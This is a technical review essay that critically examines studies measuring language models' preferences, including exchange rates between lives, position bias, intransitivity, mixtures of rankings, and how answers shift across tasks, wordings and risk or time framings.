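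The preference itself can also be interpreted differently, because the options are observations about the world. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't specify the starting point against which a model should judge an observation. In their example, a model that already believes cancer has a cure may assign little utility to the news of one. The same problem could affect comparisons of lives in different countries. News that ten people escaped death also implies that they were in danger, which might be more surprising, and so worse news, in one country than in another. A model could then prefer one report to the other without valuing the people differently.

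Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their utilities stay stable when the questions are presented differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The resulting utilities correlated strongly for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Changing the temperature made even less difference, with correlations above 0.99. But a correlation across very different outcomes mostly reflects large differences in utility, like the one between a horse and an asteroid impact. Raising b by 0.3 for one country would hardly affect the correlation, but with a slope of 0.2 it would multiply that country's exchange rates by 4.5.

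Others have since calculated exchange rates for newer models. The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika and several of his co-authors work, runs a public dashboard that builds on their method and includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, uses a similar method and has not been peer reviewed. These updates can show whether the order of countries persists, but the rates still depend on each model's slope, as they did for GPT-4o. The results on cycles, lotteries and held-out accuracy come from the older models.

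### Order effects read as indifference

All of these utilities depend on how the analysis handles the order in which the two outcomes are presented. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often answered "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format forces a choice. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split, which they consider the correct record of the preference.

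The clearest example is a choice between a car and a sum of money, presented in both orders. GPT-4o chose the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000, and the money in both orders when it was $10,000. At $3,000 it answered "A" both times, choosing whichever option was listed first. Its preference therefore changed in a sensible direction as the sum grew, and the order mattered only at the middle sum. Averaging over the two orders also improved held-out accuracy across a wide range of models.

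Both results are equally compatible with a plain position bias. Suppose a model adds a bonus of 6 to the logit of "A", whatever the options are, and the car's logit is otherwise 1 higher than that of $3,000. The model will answer "A" more than 99% of the time in either order. Averaging the two orders gives the car 50.3% of the choices, which looks like indifference. Without the bonus, the model would choose the car 73% of the time. If the amount of money changes enough that the difference between the options exceeds the bonus, the model will choose the same option in both orders, as GPT-4o did. Averaging would also improve the fit, because it removes most of the bonus's effect on the majority choices.

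So a model that always answers "A" may still have a preference between the options, but one that is weaker than its bias toward the letter. An analyst who can read the logits could distinguish a fixed bias from a signal of indifference by measuring the bonus for many pairs. A fixed bias would be just as large when the model strongly prefers one option, whereas a signal of indifference should disappear. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments, the bonus varied greatly from menu to menu, which counts against a fixed bias but doesn't establish that the bonus signalled anything.

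Averaging thus makes a simple rule about position look like noise. The Thurstonian model has no term for position, so it can represent an AI system that always replies "A" only with equal utilities or very large variances. Mazeika and colleagues note that order effects become rarer in larger models. Some of the increase in one-sided answers and accuracy with capability may therefore come from a weaker bias towards one letter, without any change in how the models rank the outcomes.

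### Allowing the model to be neutral

A more direct way to detect indifference is to offer it as an answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, did this with GPT-4o and the 11 countries from the exchange-rate study. They asked it to rate its preference between lives from each pair of countries, three times in each direction. One version of the scale had four points, so the model had to favour one country. The other added a middle point labelled "No preference".

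On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries got the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that the unequal values may come from the forced choice, and that such answers are largely constructed in response to the format. They note that they averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so their experiment reproduces the general finding but not the ten-to-one figure.

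This interpretation fits their wider results. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between different countries' average answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another experiment, the models compared job application letters written to express different cultural values. Which values they favoured depended on whether they were asked to give reasons before rating the letters.

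But a neutral answer may not reflect indifference. Developers train assistants to avoid offensive statements, and "No preference" is the obvious safe reply to a question about whose life is worth more. A person who discriminates in practice might also report no preference in a survey.

The neutral answers also conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' explanation of order effects. If GPT-4o were indifferent between all countries, and expressed indifference by always answering "A", averaging over both orders would have produced an even split for every pair with equal numbers of lives, and the exchange rates would all have been close to one. They weren't, so either "No preference" doesn't mean indifference, or GPT-4o consistently favours certain countries when forced to choose between countries it values equally.

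Asking the model to choose between unequal numbers of lives would help decide between these explanations. A model that values all lives equally should prefer saving two people to saving one, wherever they live, so it should stop answering "No preference" as soon as the numbers differ. If the model still gave that answer for one life against ten, it would be refusing to compare them. If it chose the larger group in every pair, its forced choices between equal numbers would look like tie-breaking, and an exchange rate of ten to one would describe its preferences poorly.

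## Repeated choices that a single ranking does not fit

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility scale to 500 outcomes. It predicted 92% of GPT-4o's majority choices, and under their error theory, the rest are noise. Chawla and colleagues argue that noise around one ranking cannot explain the contradictions in language models' answers, and that many models behave as if they switched between several rankings.

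The argument starts from two conditions on the rates at which a model picks one option over another. Suppose it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 50% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the higher of the two rates. A model that picks A over C 60% of the time meets the weak condition but falls 20 percentage points short of the strong one.

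A chooser with one utility scale and the same noise for every option always meets the strong condition. How often it picks one option over another depends only on the gap between their utilities, and a larger gap never makes it less likely to pick the better option. The gap between A and C is the sum of the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C, so it is at least as large as either.

### Measuring the shortfall

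Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with human participants.

Fifty items form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by their average share of wins. For each set of three, with A highest and C lowest, they calculated how far the model fell short of the strong condition, and then averaged over all the sets:

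D = average of max(max(p_AB, p_BC) − p_AC, 0).

Here p_AB is the share of answers that favour A over B. Even a chooser that meets the strong condition will usually have a positive D, because p_AC will be too low by chance in some sets, and sets where it is too high by chance count as zero instead of offsetting them.

To estimate how much of D could be due to chance, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts a pair's result from the gap between the two items' average win shares. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls, so it represents every theory with one scale and common noise. They used it to simulate 1,000 datasets of the same size and calculated D for each. In nearly all cases, the real D was higher than chance could plausibly explain. This also held when they analyzed each combination of wording and order separately, so mixing wordings or orders did not create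 the contradictions.

The excess varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, the median excess across the eight combinations was 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B and 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but negligible. An excess that small could come from the method, because gaps in win shares only approximate gaps in utility.

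### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues explain this with Condorcet's paradox, in which combining individually consistent rankings produces a cycle. The table shows which choices each of three rankings produces.

| Ranking, best first | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Share of choices if each ranking applies a third of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

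No ranking has a yes in all three columns, so the three shares add up to at most 2 in any mixture of rankings. If the shares are equal, each can therefore reach two-thirds but no higher. If a model picked A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, switching between rankings could not explain its choices.

To look for such rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models:

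P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

At each comparison, the chooser draws ranking k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ, it then picks between the options by coin flip. Otherwise, its choice probabilities come from applying the logistic function σ to that ranking's scores θ. The coin flip allows for models that refuse to choose or say they are picking at random. In the terms used for human choices, this is a random preference model with a tremble and some Fechner noise within each ranking.

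The effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), summarises the weights πₖ. It is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. The human answers to the moral dilemmas, for example, gave three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which is an effective number of 2.57. The 59% ranking tends to spare children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. The 26% ranking spares law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors, at the expense of children and pregnant women.

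| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

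*The fitting algorithm did not converge properly.

Gemma 4 has a single ranking on the moral dilemmas, and it resembles the most common human one. DeepSeek-R1's figure of 4.89 rankings is close to the method's maximum of five, so the method might have found more with a higher limit. The method was also less accurate on simulated data with five rankings than on data with fewer. The figure is therefore better evidence that one ranking is too few than that there are about five.

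Chawla and colleagues then tested whether the extra rankings improve predictions. They hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture to the rest and predicted the hidden results. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues say the gains are limited there because the models use close to one ranking, but their own estimates are clearly above one for five of the seven models on jokes and four on populations.

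The number of rankings also doesn't correspond to the contradictions that the mixture is meant to explain. OLMo's answers about half-lives had an excess of 7.7 points, among the largest in the study, and Gemma 4's answers to the moral dilemmas had an excess of 3.3 points. Yet the fitted mixture has only one ranking in each case, and a single ranking with coin flips always meets the strong condition. Part of the mismatch may arise because the excesses come from separate wordings and orders, while the mixture uses the pooled answers. Some of the contradictions may also have a cause other than switching between rankings.

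### One scale with unequal noise

Choices based on a single utility scale can violate the strong condition if the utilities of some options vary more than others. Suppose a Thurstonian chooser's utilities for A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. It picks A over B 63% of the time, because Φ(1/√(3² + 0.1²)) = 0.63, and A over C 75% of the time. It almost always picks B over C. The strong condition requires it to pick A over C almost always too, about 25 percentage points more often than it does.

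Chawla and colleagues' test rules out a single scale only if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. They count Mazeika and colleagues' model among the theories the test rejects, but that model gives each outcome its own variance. As the example shows, the model's predictions can fail the strong condition, so the test does not refute the model.

The fitted mixture also does not show whether the choices come from several rankings or from a single scale with noise. The chooser in the example has one noisy option on a single scale, yet it behaves exactly like one that uses the ranking A, B, C 63% of the time, B, A, C 12% of the time and B, C, A 25% of the time. Each answer in the data is a separate draw, so we cannot tell which answers came from the same ranking. A fairer test would compare the mixture's predictions with those of a Thurstonian model with unequal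 variances, which Chawla and colleagues did not include.

One of the paper's examples looks a lot like a noisy option. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third, and the ranking with the most weight puts it 41st. A single scale on which Denver's position is very uncertain would explain much of this, although a normal distribution would put Denver near the middle more often than these rankings do.

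Chawla and colleagues attribute multiple rankings on factual questions to confusion about particular items, such as the population of Denver for DeepSeek-R1. They attribute multiple rankings on moral questions to competing systems of value, and compare a model to a "parliament of thoughts" whose members come from the many people who wrote its training text. But the fit looks the same in both cases, and only the topic suggests a different interpretation. Some of the moral rankings are also hard to recognise as value systems. Under one of Gemma 3's rankings, a pregnant woman is spared but a child in a stroller is sacrificed. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings need independent validation, for example from the models' written reasoning.

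A violation of the weak condition would be stronger evidence against a single scale, because the majority choices in a Thurstonian model never form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues show one such cycle, in which GPT-OSS would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. One cycle picked from 19,600 sets of three could be due to chance, and their tables give the excess only for the strong condition. Researchers could apply a formal test, such as the one in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026).

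Researchers disagree about whether people's preferences are intransitive. Loomes and colleagues concluded that they systematically are, while Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking. For language models, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) compared the choices of ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with two models of noisy but transitive choice. The choices were generally transitive, and the only violations came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

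### Better outcomes that lose more often

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested choices between options whose order is hard to dispute. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing one property, forming a "ladder". In one ladder, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The worst version is a faint flicker of contentment, and the best is the most intense happiness of the person's life. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and by GPT-5.5.

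The model then chose between each of the seven versions and each of the same 30 other outcomes, with 20 trials per pair, half in each order. It should choose a better version over any fixed alternative at least as often as a worse one, so Ajayi and colleagues counted how many of the 3,000 resulting choice-rate curves never fell as the versions improved.

When the models chose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Yet only 59.5% of the curves never fell as the outcome improved. MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, an online presentation of the study, shows GLM-4.5 choosing between a person's happiness and saving one alligator from death. The model's preference for the happiness weakened at two of the six steps to a better version of it.

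A large fall of this kind would also count against a mixture of rankings. If the better version is above the worse one in every ranking, it is also above the alligator in any ranking where the worse version is, so the share can't fall. If the model sometimes prefers the worse version to the better one, the fall can be no larger than the share of times it does so. A Thurstonian model has the same limit, even with unequal variances.

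The size of the falls is hard to judge because Ajayi and colleagues used a temperature of zero. If one version of the happiness leads the alligator by 0.1 in logits and the next trails it by 0.1, the model goes from always choosing the happiness to never choosing it. At a temperature of 1, the same change would lower the share of answers choosing the happiness only from 52.5% to 47.5%. Repeating a question 20 times at a temperature of zero does not help much, because the answer barely varies.

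The table shows some of the 16 configurations tested. R² measures how closely a curve that only rises or only falls fits the model's choices.

| Model | Better version chosen | Curves that never fall | R² | Curves with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 0.955 | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 0.962 | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 0.914 | 66.3% |
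| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% | 0.932 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 0.880 | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 0.853 | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 base model | not reported | 10.1% | 0.964 | 87.4% |

The main score does not account for the size of a fall. The GLM-4.5 base model, which has had no training as an assistant, has the lowest score but one of the highest values of R², so its curves must contain many tiny falls. Ajayi and colleagues read its shares from token probabilities, which show falls that would not show up in 20 answers. A model that ignored the ladder and always chose the fixed alternative would score 100%, because a flat curve never falls. Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its curves are unusually flat, and it has the lowest share of curves with a significant trend. Across all 16 configurations, the correlation between these two measures is about −0.54.

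This weakens the comparison between models. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not grow with capability, partly because GPT-5.4 Mini scores higher than the larger GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. They also report that reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 points but lowered the score of the assistant version of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%. The differences between models and the effects of reasoning could both partly reflect how flat or decisive the answers are.

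Ajayi and colleagues also argue that the falls are not just noise, because noise would affect all topics equally. When models answered without reasoning, 60% of the curves about religion fell at least once, compared with 32% of those about life and species. But Fechner noise causes the most errors when two options are close in value, and some topics may have more of these close choices. The comparison also depends on one ladder about religion and four about life and species.

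### Seven moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling error by reading the models' answer probabilities directly. They asked the models which of two wrongs was worse, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats or a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. Each set contained seven wrongs, one for each of seven moral principles, which gave 21 pairs. The six sets ranged from most to least severe. Five models judged every set in both orders of presentation, which produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

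| Model | Majority choices form a ranking | Follows one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair | Fits a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, out of 60 | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The majority choices met the weak condition in 36 of the 60 sets, far more than chance would produce, because only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices form a ranking. In the other 24 sets, the majority choices formed a cycle, which no single utility scale with independent noise can produce, even if some options are noisier than others.

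Mixed rankings do not explain these cycles either. Wasson and colleagues checked whether any weighted average of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce each set of probabilities. It could for 13 sets, all of which also met the weak condition, so no mixture fits any of the 24 sets with a cycle. Chawla and colleagues' model would fail on those 24 sets too, however many components it had. Coin flips and Bradley–Terry noise would not change this, because a mixture of rankings can already reproduce the choice probabilities they create.

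However, a model fails the mixture test for even small violations. If it picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time each, and its choices come from a mixture of rankings, it must pick A over C at least 98% of the time. A model that does so only 95% of the time fails, though it follows one ranking almost perfectly. In one set, Llama 4 followed a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair and still failed the mixture test.

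Position bias may also have affected the results, because each set used only one order of presentation. Swapping the order changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second-least bad in the other. In the five cases where Grok, Gemini or Llama 4 produced a ranking in both orders, the second ranking was nearly the reverse of the first, which a transitivity test can't detect. This could happen if the models tended to give the same answer, "1" or "2", after the wrongs changed places, or if the analysis mismatched answers and wrongs after the swap.

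When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models met the weak condition and fitted a mixture of rankings. But this average combines different wrongs as well as different orders. They did not report an average over only the two orders for the same seven wrongs, which would reduce the position bias without combining different wrongs and would show more clearly whether the cycles come from the models' moral judgements.

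## Stability across tasks, wordings and time

Every utility estimate from pooled choices assumes preference stability, meaning that the same parameters govern all of those choices. Suppose an AI system chooses A over B in 90 of 100 answers in one session and in 10 of 100 in the next. An analyst who pools the sessions counts 100 choices of each option and concludes that the system is indifferent, although it had a clear preference in each session. A Fechner model with equal utilities fits the pooled share exactly, so the analyst can't detect the change from the fit.

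### One set of parameters or two

The likelihood-ratio test checks this assumption by fitting the same answers twice. One fit uses a single probability of choosing A for both sessions, and the other gives each session its own. The test statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods:

LR = 2(ln L_separate − ln L_pooled).

The pooled fit gives each of the 200 answers a probability of 0.5, so its log likelihood is 200 ln 0.5 = −138.6. The separate fit uses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its log likelihood is 2(90 ln 0.9 + 10 ln 0.1) = −65.0. The statistic is therefore about 147. The separate fit has an extra parameter, so it can never do worse, and chance alone usually makes it do slightly better. But if the true probability had not changed, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of experiments. (It would follow a chi-squared distribution with one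 degree of freedom, because there is one extra parameter.)

The same method can test a whole utility function. With Buchanan and Foster's portfolio model, an analyst could fit the risk attitude β and the scale κ to both sessions together, then to each session separately, and compare the fits with two degrees of freedom. A third fit, with one β and a separate κ for each session, would show whether only the AI system's decisiveness had changed. A single pair of options often can't show this, because a fall from 90% to 60% in how often the system chooses one option could come from a smaller difference in utility or a smaller scale. But a fall from 90% to 10% can't come from the scale alone, because no positive scale reverses the sign of a difference in utility.

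A small change can produce a large statistic when there are many answers. With 100,000 answers per session, a move from 50% to 51% gives a statistic of about 20. The test also assumes that the answers within a session are independent. If an early reply stays in the conversation and the model copies it, two otherwise identical sessions can differ significantly. An experimenter needs several sessions of each kind to learn how much ordinary sessions vary.

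Pooling answers across people creates a similar problem. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two patients should receive a kidney, giving each model the same 14 choices 60 times. The less popular patient got between 0.2% and 6.2% of a model's answers, but 17.3% of people's. Dickerson and colleagues contrast human variability with the models' determinism, but the human figure combines answers from many people. Disagreement between people with fixed preferences could produce the whole 17.3%, so the comparison doesn't show that one person is less consistent than one model.

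### The same question inside different writing tasks

In most preference experiments, models answer questions without any surrounding task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same questions inside four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. They compared the answers across tasks and with a neutral version. They named the task at the top of each prompt and, after the two options, told the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before it chose. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models.

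Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries, two at a time, on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and two were more objective (democracy and life expectancy). For each model and trait, they tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts, which made 300 comparisons. The difference was significant in 37% of them, when chance alone would give about 5%. The test adds up the shifts over all 105 pairs of countries, so it can miss shifts that go in opposite directions and cancel out.

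The other experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method on 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and threats to the AI itself. Trhlik and colleagues asked about every pair of outcomes and fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each context.

| Model | Country comparisons with a significant difference | Outcomes that change rank between at least two contexts | Median shift in exchange rates |
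|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 44% | 1.69-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 60% | 2.49-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 70% | 2.33-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 60% | 2.15-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 3.68-fold |
| Average | 37% | 60.8% | 2.47-fold |

The broad ranking of outcomes changed little between contexts. The average rank correlation between two contexts was 0.96, and outcomes moved by an average of 2.5 places out of 50. The 60.8% figure includes every outcome whose rank differed significantly in at least one of ten pairs of contexts. In a single pair, 21.9% of outcomes differed significantly. World events, such as a nuclear war or a cure for Alzheimer's disease, were the most stable, with significant differences in 7% of comparisons, compared with 24% for human lives and 34% for animals.

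Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. This seems at odds with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with capability, but a shift of a given size is also easier to detect when a model's answers are less noisy.

Mazeika and colleagues had used fitted curves to calculate exchange rates. Trhlik and colleagues instead divided one outcome's fitted utility by another's, with "no change" set to zero. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest, which gave the median of 2.47. When they compared two contexts at a time, the typical shift was 1.55-fold. The two figures describe much the same spread, because the largest and smallest of five estimates usually differ more than two estimates picked at random. Neither figure is corrected for sampling error, so five reruns of one context would also give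 a ratio above 1. With a random error of 10% in each rate, the largest of five would typically be about 1.26 times the smallest. Very large shifts can come from outcomes whose utility is close to zero. If such a utility rises from 0.01 to 0.1, every rate that has it as the denominator falls to a tenth of its previous value.

The utility of saving a life, relative to that of receiving $1 million or $100 million, varied 1.89-fold across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, but this would follow only if utility were proportional to money. For example, if $1 million has a utility of 2 and $100 million a utility of 3, then raising the utility of a life from 2 to 3 increases its ratio to the utility of $1 million by half, but raises its monetary equivalent from $1 million to $100 million.

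Paraphrasing the questions or changing the temperature had much less effect than changing the task. On the country questions, Llama 3.3 70B's choices differed significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts. When Trhlik and colleagues paraphrased the questions, 3 of 30 comparisons were significant, and when they changed the temperature, 8 of 150 were. Chance could easily explain both results. The effects of context also had a consistent direction, which random noise would not produce. Relative to its own average, every model favoured countries of the Global South more when writing a vlog, and countries of the Global North more under the neutral prompt. So a neutral prompt doesn't measure a model's average preference across contexts.

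### A changed preference or a changed question

Choosing for a vlog may be a different decision from choosing without a task, because the vlog prompt has the model speak as the user who will present the script. The model's choice may therefore reflect what that person would say or what viewers would enjoy. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects. Their practical conclusion, that a measured preference describes a model only in the contexts tested, holds in either case.

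The objective questions provide some evidence that something besides the decision changes. Which of two countries has the higher life expectancy doesn't depend on the audience. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to this question differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts, those of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral in four, and Qwen's in none. The writing task must therefore also affect answers in some other way, perhaps by making the model less careful, and this effect could also occur when the model compares lives.

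In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other contexts. Pupils may argue for views they don't hold, so the essay may have changed the model's task rather than its preferences. To test this, researchers could let the model finish the essay and then ask it to make the choice itself, with stated consequences. A return to the neutral ranking would suggest that the essay had changed the task.

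A sensible chooser may choose differently in different contexts. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount. They estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it switches between the gamble and the sure payment. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself, at 9.48 for another AI and at 7.98 for a person. Being more cautious with another person's winnings is easy to defend. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in all three cases, which makes it more predictable but doesn't make its preferences more coherent.

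The number of options can also change the question. For *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,079 moral dilemmas with six possible actions, one for each of six moral values. They asked models about one action on its own, or let them choose among two, three or six. GPT-4o rarely chose the action that reflected sanctity when it had alternatives, but agreed with it fairly often when it stood alone. Jotautaitė and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but a person can approve of an action and still prefer another, so only the versions with two or more options test a ranking.

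Developers have begun to run such tests themselves. For the April 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a new model) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had models choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 synthetic tasks, according to *Task Preferences*, an online digest of the card. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the choices. Trhlik and colleagues cite the card as early evidence that preferences shift substantially with who asks and how, but note that it covers only one family of models and a narrow scenario about AI welfare.

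### Money sooner or later

Pooling results from both orders of presentation can hide an unstable answer, as choices between sooner and later rewards show. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Each model answered 960 prompts, which combined three sizes of the later reward, both orders, two label styles, eight framings and ten time-horizon conditions. One of those ten conditions stated no horizon, so neither answer was wrong. The table shows the share of choices for the later reward in that condition.

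| Model | Later reward listed second | Later reward listed first | Both orders pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 92% | 100% | 96% |

Haiku and Sonnet usually chose whichever option came second, though in the pooled figures they seem to have only a mild preference for waiting. If we treat the 48 prompts in each order as independent answers, the likelihood-ratio statistic for the effect of order on Haiku's choices is about 76. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute both models' choices purely to order bias, which is a slight overstatement because Sonnet also leans toward the later reward. Its log odds of choosing that reward are 2.75 in one order and −1.59 in the other. The average is 0.58, which corresponds to choosing the later reward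 64% of the time without the bias.

Other prompts stated a horizon. With a horizon of one to five years, only the earlier reward of $20,000 would arrive in time, so it was the right answer. Qwen3 4B Instruct still chose the later reward about half the time. At a horizon of two years, it always took whichever option came first, so all its answers changed when the order was swapped. With no stated horizon, the same model almost always chose the later reward. Changing the labels from a and b to x and y had little effect on most models. Changing the framing, for example to a personal choice or a committee decision, shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and others' hardly at all.

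Claude Opus 4.7 chose the earlier reward at every horizon below ten years, and the later one almost always at horizons of ten years or more. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute this to a fixed cutoff rather than reasoning about when the reward arrives. But the later reward arrives after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. Changing the delivery date would distinguish the two explanations.

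How patient a model appears also depends on the method of measurement. On a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later, Qwen3 4B had a discount rate k of 0.0025. In the usual formula, a reward r in t days is worth r/(1 + kt), so $100 in 100 days is worth $80 to this model. For people, with a k of 0.013, it is worth $43. Rios-Sialer and colleagues then varied the later reward in each question to find the amount at which the model changed its answer. This gave a median k of 0.018, which makes the same $100 worth $36. So the model looks more patient than people on the questionnaire and less patient when the rewards are varied, although the human figure comes from the questionnaire alone. When the model reasoned before answering, varying the reward changed its answer on only 10 of the 27 questions, compared with 26 without reasoning. In one case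 it took $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week.

### Steady answers from arithmetic

Newer models often give much steadier answers about risk. Mikaelson and colleagues tested OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 on the choice between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. From one generation to the next, the certainty equivalent mostly varied less, both between repeats of the same prompt and when the researchers changed the order, answer format or presentation, or asked for reasoning. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models also rose, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that takes the gamble over 9 tokens but not over 10, the gamble's expected value, scores about 9.5. GPT-5.6 is therefore essentially risk-neutral.

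Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the two trends occur because newer models calculate the expected payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. Earlier models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or reasoned first, which supports this explanation because both make the calculation easier.

Claude Opus 5 is the exception among current models. Its certainty equivalent varied with a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens between repeats, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all stayed below 0.04. Showing it the sure amounts together instead of separately moved its certainty equivalent by 1.459 tokens, and swapping the order moved it by 0.950. Neither change affected the other three models. Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 is "substantially more stable", but their figures measure spread, and Opus 5 has the largest, so it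 is the least stable of the four.

Answers can also be stable for reasons other than arithmetic. In some realistic scenarios, a bad result led to a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge. Models avoided these risks even when the expected payoff favoured taking them, and rewording barely changed their answers. Rewording changed cautious models' answers much more when the bad result was only a lower quantity, such as less revenue. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that answers are stable when the scenario makes one rule obvious, whatever the rule is.

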